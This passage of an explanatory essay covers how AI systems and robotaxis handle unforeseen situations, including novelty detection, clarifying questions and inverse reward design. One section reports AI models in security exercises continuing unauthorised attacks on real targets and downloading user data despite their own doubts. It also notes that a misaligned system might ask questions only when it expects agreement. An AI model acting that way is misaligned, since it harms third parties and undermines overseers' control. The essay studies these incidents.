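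In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citation since March. Both statements can be true, and citations are an incomplete measure because a car can pass a bus without getting one.

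### A city with its traffic lights out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo had planned for traffic light failures. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that this had worked well in smaller power cuts.

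This time, lights failed across nearly a third of the city and many cars sent requests for help at once. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests created a backlog and some answers came late. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped short of the junction with their hazard lights on, and others that stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

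A backlog like this can build up when requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If five arrive each minute, every car gets a prompt answer, but if fifteen arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A company would not find this problem by testing one car at one dark junction.

According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. The city and its residents wanted the cars to cross carefully and leave the roads clear for emergency crews. Stopping may have seemed safe for each car on its own, but many stopped cars could block an ambulance.

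Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company then updated the whole fleet to cross dark junctions "more decisively" and promised better emergency procedures. The update also gave the cars information about power cuts, so that they could allow for the whole area being affected.

Driverless cars have since had trouble in other unusual conditions. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on how they should operate during major events and emergencies after stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers,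 2026) reports that some cars had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. Both recalls involved situations in which the car had to follow a temporary arrangement that overrode the usual rules of the road.

### Which kind of failure was each one?

All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a false assumption about the internet and a missing requirement to stay within the exercise. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been sealed. It is less certain that writing down the requirement would have been enough. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay in scope immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped only 40 per cent of the time, and these runs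 lasted hundreds of actions.

Mythos 5 carried on when it had just written that its target might be real. Anthropic would certainly have objected if someone had described that behaviour beforehand, so "misaligned" seems the right label, whatever the model believed. One could argue that the model was only unable to work out where it was, since keeping track of evidence over a long run is harder than judging one piece of it, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But this does not explain why it continued after writing down its own doubt.

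In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The model's internet access was intentional in that test, which makes it harder to blame everything on the open connection.

The case that Opus 4.7 was misaligned is weaker, because it mostly held back once it had a clear sign that it lacked permission. A missing requirement explains much of what it did. Still, a careful person would have asked before attacking a company they knew to be real, and in reruns the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. The early Opus 4.6 is harder to classify because it repeatedly tried to do the right thing and the command failed. But it could have done nothing, and instead it broke into someone else's machine.

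So far these judgements rest on Anthropic's analysis of its own models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to the records and to employees, who may share confidential information.

The original school-bus fault fits the definition of misalignment, though road-safety officials do not usually use that term for cars. The car could have stayed where it was, but it left because it gave priority to the wrong rule. The fault also fits two of the other labels. The car wrongly predicted that it was in the way, which is a failure of ability, and nothing in its design ensured that stopping for children came first. Waymo's update added that requirement, which would have helped even if the car's predictions had not improved.

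The failure during the power cut came mainly from a false assumption. The cars could cross dark junctions, but the system for confirming their decisions could not handle so many requests. In the Austin case of January 2026, a remote assistant made the immediate mistake. The car had stopped and sent the right question, but the system relied on the answer being correct. Waymo could have required the car to stay stopped if its own cameras showed the stop arms out, but a car that overrules its human assistants would cause trouble in other situations. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the other incidents after the update. Waymo needs to repair the software again if the old fault has persisted, or change how remote staff work if they gave wrong answers.

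## Can a system tell that it is outside the conditions it was built for?

A driverless car can compare its position with a map, so it can easily tell when it has left the area where it is allowed to drive. It can check its speed and the time of day similarly. These checks work because someone listed the conditions beforehand. To catch situations that nobody listed, engineers use *novelty detection*, methods that flag inputs or events unlike those a system was built or trained for.

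Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, describes a program that counts insects from streams. The mix of species shows which pollutants have been in the water, so he and his colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 specimens from each of 54 groups of insects. It identified about 90 per cent correctly. But the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and rubbish. The classifier had to give everything in the net one of its 54 labels, even if none was correct. In 2011, a simple estimate suggested that any attempt to separate unfamiliar insects from familiar ones would get about 20 per cent of each wrong. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until somebody solved this problem.

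### A classifier that cannot answer "none of these"

Most classifiers compute a score for each class they were trained on, then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs might give a photograph of a cat a score of 12 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". The usual conversion depends only on the difference between the scores, and turns a difference of 5 into a 99.3 per cent probability of "cat". If a photograph of an aeroplane scores 6 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the classifier also gives it a 99.3 per cent probability of "cat".

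Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, argued that a recognition system must be able to label an input as unknown, as well as assign inputs to the classes it knows. This task is called *open-set recognition*. In their example, a program learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. It labels any image on the dogs' side as a dog, however far the image is from the training images of dogs, so it labels a raccoon as a dog.

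They also measured how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. The insect classifier was trained on 54 classes and has to identify the same 54. Its task has an openness of zero if the streams contain only those classes, and about 71 per cent if they contain 1,200 kinds of insect.

Their remedy was to penalise *open space risk*, the share of the region labelled "dog" that is far from every known dog. The program balances this penalty against its errors on the training data. It adds a second boundary on the far side of the dogs and labels something a dog only if it falls between the two. Moving the boundaries closer together excludes more raccoons, but also more unusual dogs.

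Many detectors compute a single *novelty score* for each input and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The score may be the classifier's uncertainty or the distance from the new input to the nearest training examples. Dietterich describes a self-driving van from the early 1990s whose score measured how poorly its neural network reproduced the camera image. The same network chose the steering angle, so a poor reproduction meant that the angle was probably unreliable too.

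Engineers have to accept some mistakes wherever they set the threshold. Lowering it catches more novel inputs but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What a novelty score measures

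Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores don't measure novelty. A classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among its labels. That choice may be hard for a blurred photograph of an ordinary cat but easy for an aeroplane, even if the classifier has no label for aeroplanes.

Distance has a different weakness because the detector measures it using the features that the classifier learned in training, and training does not reward learning features that the task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A common distance score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. They found that larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying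 problem.

Dietterich suggests that these networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than novelty itself. A network trained without images of elephants may give an elephant a high novelty score because the animal's head activates few learned features, not because of its trunk and tusks. A network trained on elephants would not register the wings on a winged elephant and would label it an ordinary one. It might also wrongly flag a familiar animal as novel when it is half hidden behind a tree.

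This would explain why the highest raw score is a somewhat better guide than the probability. In the invented example above, the cat and the aeroplane had the same probability, but the cat's highest score was 12 and the aeroplane's was 6. In one experiment with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones, the highest raw score gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the probability. Two distance-based methods gave AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44.

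Dietterich expects training on much more varied data to help, because a network with richer features can represent an object that was not in its training data and tell it apart from those that were. In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), he reports major improvements from models trained this way but adds that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

### When detection can be learned at all

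*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a mathematical study of the limits of detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. A detector usually trains only on familiar inputs, since nobody can collect examples of things that nobody has thought of. Detection is learnable, in the paper's sense, if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for every kind of novel input within a stated range.

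Under fairly general conditions, a system cannot learn from familiar inputs alone how best to detect novel ones if the two overlap. Suppose a fifth of familiar insects and a fifth of unfamiliar ones produce the same blurred photograph. A detector makes the fewest mistakes by treating the blur as familiar if unfamiliar insects are rare, and as novel if they are the majority. The training data contain no unfamiliar insects, so the detector cannot learn from them how common such insects will be, and more of the same data would not help.

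Detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. However many training examples a detector has, there are gaps between them, and an input that falls into a gap could be familiar or novel. Detection becomes possible if novel inputs always differ from familiar ones by more than some known distance. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else.

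In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reached similar conclusions under a more lenient definition of learnability, which sets no fixed limit on the number of examples a method may need. They suggest that existing detectors may do well in practice partly because the benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. In some benchmarks, for instance, a detector trained on handwritten digits has to flag photographs, which differ from digits in both content and style.

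Under the theorems, a detector can be useful in particular settings, but none can work everywhere. The minimum distance is itself an assumption about the environment, and it may be false.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector that works well will raise mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95 per cent of novel cases but also flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are novel, and it flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar cases. The share of alarms that are real is

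95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 per cent. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If one case in ten were novel, however, 68 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, so developers cannot work out from that number alone how many alarms will be false in use.

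The alarms are still informative. A case that sets off an alarm is about 19 times as likely to be novel as a case picked at random, while a case that sets off no alarm has about a one in 19,000 chance of being novel. Having 53 false alarms for every real one might be tolerable if an alarm only sends a photograph to a biologist, but not if it makes a car brake hard.

A lasting change is easier to detect because it affects one case after another. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a camera has been damaged, and the same detector raises three alarms in a row, the chance of damage rises to about 87 per cent. This assumes the alarms are independent, but a single foggy morning could set off a series of false ones.

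### Changing the rules in the middle of a game

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested AI agents on lasting changes to their tasks. Ten teams built agents, and six built tests based on image recognition, activity recognition, and games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. Each agent trained on the normal version of a task, then faced a series of games or images. At some point in the series, the testers changed something without warning and kept the change in place. Holder and colleagues list eight types of change, including new objects, new actions and new goals. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight in three domains and a military simulation.

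A trial counted as correctly detected only if the agent reported a change after it happened and not before. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each game would have only about an 8 per cent chance of getting through 50 normal games without one, so it could not afford to report every oddity. The testers also measured how well agents coped, using a ratio called *novelty reaction performance*:

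NRP = the agent's performance after the change / a standard agent's performance before it

If the standard agent won 60 per cent of normal games and the new agent won 45 per cent of changed ones, the ratio would be 0.75.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an early evaluation in Monopoly, with 100 games per trial against three simpler opponents. The agent detected changes to the game between 32 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of change. It won 76 per cent of its games when nothing changed, and 82 per cent after a change that it detected only 32 per cent of the time. After another change, which it detected 48 per cent of the time, it won 29 per cent, not much better than the 25 per cent that four equal players would average.

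Holder and colleagues report the same pattern across the whole programme. How well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents did well because their methods never relied on whatever had changed. Describing the change correctly did not help agents much either.

Agents had one advantage over image classifiers, because they could explore and see the results. For example, an agent called HYDRA compared what happened with what it had predicted, treated a mismatch as a sign of novelty, and looked for a change to its model of the game that would explain the difference.

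People were better than the agents at these tasks. Human players in *NovPhy* (2023) scored above 80 per cent on most of the 40 combinations of physics puzzles and changes they were tested on. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice the change also adapted less well, so detection seems to matter sometimes. The agents are several years old, and today's models might do better.

In the military simulation described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent that detected a change earned half a point if it understood the change only well enough to abort the mission, and a full point if it completed the mission.

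### Questions with no good answer

Language models have trained on so much text that it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to them, so researchers often test instead whether a model notices that a question rests on a false assumption. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims and worded a request about each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence supporting the claim. Even with reasoning turned on, the models, all from 2025, failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. With the most forceful wording, they failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent.

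Developers can apparently train models to do much better. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other developer's on 100 nonsense questions from the BullshitBench benchmark, and that extended reasoning made most other developers' models worse. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that Anthropic's models eventually challenged more than 90 per cent of such prompts, whereas earlier models from all developers had accepted at least half.

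A model that answers an impossible question may not have detected that the question is impossible, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for signs of the second case in 11 open models, using pairs of possible and impossible problems in mathematics and programming. One impossible problem asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A simple measurement of a model's internal activity before it began to answer separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.939, yet the models often answered the impossible ones.

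The internal signal for impossibility had almost nothing in common with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu could change whether a model treated a problem as invalid by strengthening or weakening the impossibility signal. So a model can have usable information about a problem and not act on it, much as Mythos 5 carried on after writing that its target might be real.

False assumptions in everyday questions are harder to detect than impossible mathematics, which follows fixed rules. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five small models on real questions from Reddit. The models' confidence in their answers was little or no better than chance at identifying questions with false assumptions, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the assumptions were sound gave 0.67 at best, and measuring their internal activity gave 0.69 to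 0.78.

Telling a model to check the assumptions in every question led it to challenge 57 per cent of the sound questions. When Wagner gave this instruction only for questions that the internal measurement had flagged, the share of justified challenges tripled. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite problem in a model that runs on users' devices. The model refused fewer than 1 per cent of 150 sound questions but made up answers to 69 per cent of 110 questions with false premises.

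Some misconceptions are hard to spot because every statement in the request is true. In one of the 8,115 questions in Ai2's benchmark *XYBench* (2026), a user asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. The frosting slides because the cupcakes are still warm, not because it is too thin.

### Familiar inputs with a new significance

A new camera may make every photograph slightly unfamiliar without affecting anything people care about. Scheirer (2024), in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, calls this *nuisance novelty*. He argues that a system that detects novelty also needs to estimate how much the change matters, because detection is not useful in itself.

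A change can also make a system's decisions wrong without making any input unfamiliar. Suppose an airline's refund model correctly rejects a request about a four-hour delay on Monday. On Tuesday, a new law takes effect that entitles passengers to a refund if their flight is more than three hours late. The airline would now break the law if the model rejected an identical request from another passenger.

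A novelty detector computes its score from the input, the trained model and the training data. If the law changes overnight and the same request arrives on Monday and Tuesday, none of these has changed, so the detector gives both requests the same score. Lowering the threshold enough to flag Tuesday's request would also flag Monday's. The detector looks for inputs x that are unlikely under P(x), the distribution of inputs seen in training, but the new law has changed P(y | x), which describes the right answer y for a given input.

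The passenger's request does not fit the standard categories of distribution shift that Li and colleagues describe. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the right labels stay the same. In a *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. Here the request looks the same as before, and both "pay" and "reject" are familiar answers.

Sometimes conditions change without changing the correct label. If a state decides to protect one of the 54 groups of insects, the classifier will still identify that group correctly, but the researchers may need a permit to collect it.

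*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON focused on novelty that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world. After the new refund law, everything the model assumes about flights and delays may still be true. The law changed the requirements R in D, S ⊨ R, whereas novelty detection is meant to detect failures of the assumptions D.

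SAIL-ON did include changed goals. In one of Holder and colleagues' chess examples, a player has to capture one of each type of piece to win, although the board looks the same. An agent could discover this because a game would continue after an apparent checkmate. The refund model receives no such feedback when it wrongly rejects a passenger.

Some changes in significance do eventually affect the inputs. Passengers may begin to mention the new law, and a detector could flag the unfamiliar wording, but by then the model may already have rejected many valid requests. Adding the date to each request would not help, because every new date is unfamiliar, so the detector would have to either flag every request or ignore the date.

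An AI agent with access to the news could read about the law, though it would still have to work out that the law applies to its task. Dietterich lists new regulations among the disturbances that a safe system must detect and correct for, and noted in 2024 that only people were doing this. Unless the refund model has a source of information besides the requests, someone at the airline has to notice the law and change the model.

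## What should a system do in a case its instructions do not cover?

Suppose an AI agent is preparing a hospital patient to go home. The hospital's records list 5 mg a day of a blood thinner and the pharmacy's list 2 mg, and the agent has no instructions about conflicting records. It could stop work on the case or ask a doctor. It could infer what the hospital would want, perhaps to use the more recent record. Or it could do part of the job, drafting the rest of the discharge letter and leaving the dose blank. Each of these can be right in one case and harmful in another.

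### Stopping

A system can stop without understanding the situation. A novelty score, for instance, can trigger a halt even though it does not identify what is new. Stopping also tends to keep other choices open. If an agent leaves a patient's dose undecided tonight, a doctor can set it tomorrow, but nobody can undo a dose the patient has already taken.

However, designers choose the safe state in advance, so it depends on their assumptions about the environment. Waymo's cars blocked roads during the power cut because they stopped to wait for help. Inaction can also hurt people, as when a patient who goes without a blood thinner has a stroke. The command to stop also has to work. It failed when the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its broken exercise.

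Frequent stops would also make a system useless. Most alarms are false when novelty is rare, so a system that halted at every alarm would spend much of its time waiting for someone to restart it.

### Asking

An agent can learn some facts only by asking. It cannot work out from the two records alone which dose the doctor meant. The agents in AM-Bench seldom asked, and they got no answer when they did. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents do get an answer.

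The researchers took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover office work, software repair and the use of outside tools, and removed one or two pieces of information from each. They then ran agents on the incomplete tasks to find out which omissions mattered. Some made the agents fail every time, some gave mixed results, and some made no difference because the agents reliably filled the gap. The finished benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks. Agents can question a simulated user, a language model that has the missing information. It answers questions about that information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement.

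The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first without questions and then with them.

| Model | Complete task | One piece missing | Two pieces missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% → 73.7% | 38.7% → 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% → 71.1% | 43.5% → 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% → 68.4% | 40.3% → 77.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% → 76.3% | 35.5% → 67.7% |
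| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% → 63.2% | 38.7% → 66.1% |

Asking questions helped every model, but none matched its score on the complete tasks. The first three models scored 100 per cent on those because the researchers kept only tasks that all three had solved. The drop may therefore look slightly larger than it is, since the models would probably fail some of the complete tasks on a second run. Newer models may do better.

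Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. They also noticed that a vague phrase could be more harmful than a missing one. An agent that reads "the file" often assumes a particular file is meant, whereas an agent whose instructions don't mention a file may ask which one to use.

Each question an agent asks interrupts someone and delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. Ideally, an agent would ask whenever the expected benefit outweighs these drawbacks. For example, an agent might be 90 per cent sure which file the user means, in a case where a wrong guess would waste two hours and a question would take five minutes of the user's time. Guessing would waste 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If it were 98 per cent sure, guessing would waste under two and a half minutes on average, so it should go ahead. This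 calculation is easy if the agent notices that it is guessing and can sensibly estimate how often it guesses wrong, but it may do neither in a situation that nobody foresaw.

A question is also wasted if the answer does not matter or the user does not know it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both problems using reports of real software faults. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out one to three kinds of information, and gave 700 of them to a coding agent. The agent fixed 23.7 per cent of the faults, compared with 43.8 per cent when it had the complete reports.

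Vijayvargiya and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of information helped to predict success. Details of the error, such as the message or the place where the program crashed, contributed most, with an average of 0.183. Guidance on how to write the fix came next at 0.098, compared with 0.057 for a description of what the program should have done. An error message may help because it can point the agent to the faulty file. The margins of error overlap, so they treat the order as a trend and not as a firm ranking.

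Users could more easily answer questions about things they could see. Someone who reports a fault can say which web address appears in the error message, but probably not which part of the internal error handling failed. Asking more questions often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because the answers added irrelevant material. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that were both relevant and answerable. The coding agent did as well with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The user in these tests was again a language model that had read the complete report, whereas a real user might know less or more than the report contains.

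Developers can also build pauses for clarification into an agent's planning. Fairy, a phone agent that Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, breaks a request into smaller goals as it works. It carries out the clear ones and, when it reaches a vague one, waits for the user to clarify it. On a benchmark the researchers designed themselves, Fairy's completion rate for users' requirements was 33.7 per cent higher than the best rival's. Fairy also differed from its rivals in other ways, such as its memory, so the pauses may explain only part of the gain.

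Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful system's willingness to ask might reveal something about its aims. A misaligned system has more to lose than an aligned one by letting a person decide, because the person is more likely to overrule it. But counting its questions would not be enough, since it could choose to ask only when it expected the person to agree.

### Inferring what the designer meant

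An agent cannot ask about everything, so it has to infer some of what people want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes doing this by treating a reward function as evidence about the designer's wishes instead of a full statement of them.

In one example, Alice designs a robot called Rob to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function for those. If Rob then comes across lava, the reward function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that took the function literally might drive straight in.

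*Inverse reward design* takes account of the setting in which Alice wrote her reward function. She chose it because it led to good behaviour on grass and dirt. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour there, because there was no lava to avoid. Rob therefore cannot conclude from Alice's silence that she does not mind lava. In symbols, Rob's belief about what she wants is

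P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

The symbol w* is one candidate for what Alice truly wants, given as a list of weights, one for each kind of terrain. The weights she actually wrote are w̃, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. φ̃ counts how much of each terrain Rob would cross in that environment if it followed w̃. So w*·φ̃ measures how well Alice's written reward would have served her there if w* were what she really wanted. P(w*) is how plausible the candidate was to begin with, and β is higher when Rob thinks Alice is better at designing rewards. Z(w*) corrects for candidates that would have scored well whatever Alice had written.

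If Rob's route in Alice's environment crosses ten squares of dirt, one of grass and none of lava, the formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero. That weight does not affect Z(w*) either, because no route in that environment contains lava. Rob learns something about how much Alice dislikes grass, but its beliefs about lava do not change.

Rob still has to choose a route. Say going round the lava is worth 0, and driving across is worth 6 plus the unknown value of lava. Rob thinks that value is equally likely to be −20, 0 or +20. Driving across is then worth 6 on average, so a robot that maximised its average reward would drive across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had Rob judge each route by its worst case instead. Driving across could be worth −14, while going round is certain to be worth 0, so Rob goes round.

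In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the map, this robot avoided it much better than one that took the reward literally. It could do so even without a lava sensor, because the lava gave unfamiliar readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method also handles the kind of ambiguity in the airline's refund records, where a cancellation code always accompanied a cancellation by the airline. In another simulation, Rob had two sensors that gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for the lava. Training did not show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so Rob went to a target that both sensors recognised. A refund model built this way would treat a booking as doubtful if it had the code but the airline had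 not cancelled the flight.

This caution also makes Rob avoid unfamiliar things that Alice would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected Rob's uncertainty to be most useful for working out what to ask her. The method also fails if none of the candidates comes close to what she wants, and the calculation was slow even for a small grid of squares.

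Rob's behaviour when in doubt also depends on what it compares each route with. If staying put counts as neutral, Rob tends to stay where it is when very uncertain. If the behaviour that Alice's reward produced in training counts as neutral, Rob tries to repeat that behaviour. The second option worked best in the tests, probably because the new maps closely resembled the old one. A familiar routine may therefore be a better default than standing still if most of the surroundings have stayed the same.

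### Terms that nobody writes down

A human driver in Rob's place would not need the formula, because everyone knows employers do not want their vehicles driven into lava. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need to draw on this kind of shared knowledge.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" describes a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. A robot rewarded on the same terms would knock over a vase in its path, but the worker would walk round it. Her contract does not mention vases, but law and custom add an *implied term* that she should not break things. If she did, she might have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, since she does not have to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

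Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not want developers to build in a fixed set of norms, which they think would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. How the system should treat the vase depends on the situation. Nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment that doctors urgently needed for trauma patients. But if the vase were sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods, it would matter again. The system would therefore have to work out, as the worker does, how the people around it would judge the case.

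Relying on social norms is the most promising way to cover situations that nobody has listed, because a norm such as respect for other people's property applies to objects that no contract mentions. It is also more practical now than when Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed it in 2018, since today's language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about how people expect one another to behave. That probably helps explain why they meet many requirements that their prompts leave out.

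General norms cannot settle local questions, such as which of a hospital's records takes priority. Knowing a norm also does not guarantee that a system will follow it. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 described the people whose data it had downloaded as real users and still carried on. Human workers have a further reason to respect implied terms that a model lacks, because they suffer the consequences of breaking them.

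### Doing part of the job

Sometimes a system knows what people want but cannot provide all of it. Engineers can prepare for this by deciding in advance which requirements the system may relax. Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010) designed a language, *RELAX*, for writing such requirements.

An ordinary requirement states what a system SHALL do, so the system either meets it or fails. RELAX keeps this form for requirements that must always hold, and adds phrases that loosen the others. One example is a smart fridge for an older woman on a diet. In its strict form, the requirement is that the fridge SHALL detect the food packages inside it. The relaxed version is that it SHALL detect AS MANY packages AS POSSIBLE. The engineer then adds notes under four headings:

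- ENV lists what is uncertain in the environment, such as where the food is and whether it has spoiled.
- MON lists the devices that can observe it, such as tag readers, cameras and weight sensors.
- REL explains how the readings relate to the facts. A weight sensor, for instance, can show whether someone has eaten the food.
- DEP lists other requirements that this one affects.

RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to score how far the system meets a relaxed requirement. A fridge that misses two of 20 packages breaks the strict version of the requirement but nearly meets the relaxed one.

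With RELAX, useful work continues in bad conditions, and people have decided beforehand what the system may sacrifice. The hospital's agent could leave the dose blank, for example, but could never send a letter that no doctor had signed. But engineers must know in advance which requirements matter least and which facts are uncertain, so RELAX is better suited to uncertainties they have identified than to surprises. A score can also hide what has gone wrong. If both missing packages are cakes, the fridge has nearly met its requirement, but the diet may still fail. An incomplete discharge letter is safe only if the doctor can see that the dose is missing.

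### A rule for choosing between responses

Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose a gate that combines two signals to decide whether a system should continue, fall back or call a person. *Surprise* means an observation falls outside every outcome the engineers anticipated. *Regret* means another available action would have been better. In their example, a medical agent mistakes a rare but harmless heart irregularity for a cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock, when it could have notified a caregiver.

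A surprise with low regret leads only to mild changes, such as working more slowly or taking extra readings. High regret leads to a stronger response even if nothing seems surprising. The gate computes regret as

regret = min(1, P · S / T), where P = 0.1 · e^(0.15n)

Here n is the number of prompts the system has recently sent the user. S rises when the user responds slowly, refuses requests or abandons tasks. T is the user's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret builds up.

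In the worked example, a resident of a care home takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected five, which contributes to an S of 1.58. The system must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a fail-safe mode when regret reaches 0.6, and it must call for human help when regret reaches 0.8. After two unanswered prompts, with trust at 0.8, regret is 0.27 and the system carries on. After five, with trust at 0.6, regret is 0.56. If trust stayed the same, the sixth prompt would raise regret to 0.65 and the eighth to 0.87.

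Almohammadi and colleagues tested the gate in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. When they froze the sensor that detects surprises, the gate prevented every silent failure, whereas a gate that relied on surprise alone failed in 96 per cent of runs. Their gate intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72.0 for the surprise-only gate. In a separate comparison, removing the fail-safe mode and calling a person straight away increased the simulated disruption by 30 per cent without reducing false alarms. This supports having a fail-safe step between carrying on and asking for help.

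The main comparison is weak evidence about real systems. A frozen sensor cannot report surprises, so a gate that relied on it was almost bound to fail. The simulation also counted a failure when trust ran out, and trust is part of the gate's own formula.

More fundamentally, the formula does not compare the chosen action with any alternative. It mostly measures whether a user is unresponsive or annoyed. It could therefore give a high score when a resident ignores reminders, but a low score just before an unnecessary electric shock if the agent had sent few prompts. Engineers are supposed to identify better alternatives in workshops before release, but they can do this only for situations they think of.

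The second test used AgentHarm, a set of 208 scenarios in which a harmful request is part of an ordinary-looking task for an agent. The researchers recorded how seven models responded, then calculated what effect the gate would have had. It would have raised Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 95.5 to 100 per cent, but changed the other five models' rates by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Almohammadi and colleagues explain that these five models carried out the harmful tasks before regret reached the threshold, and conclude that the gate can strengthen a model's safety training but cannot replace it.

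Even the gain for two models is weak evidence about unforeseen cases. For this test, the researchers gave the gate a severity weight for each kind of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright, but an unforeseen case would have no weight assigned. The low scores of the other models are doubtful too, because for most models the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". If a model replied that it lacked access to the necessary tools, it was counted as having complied.

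### Who may fill the gap

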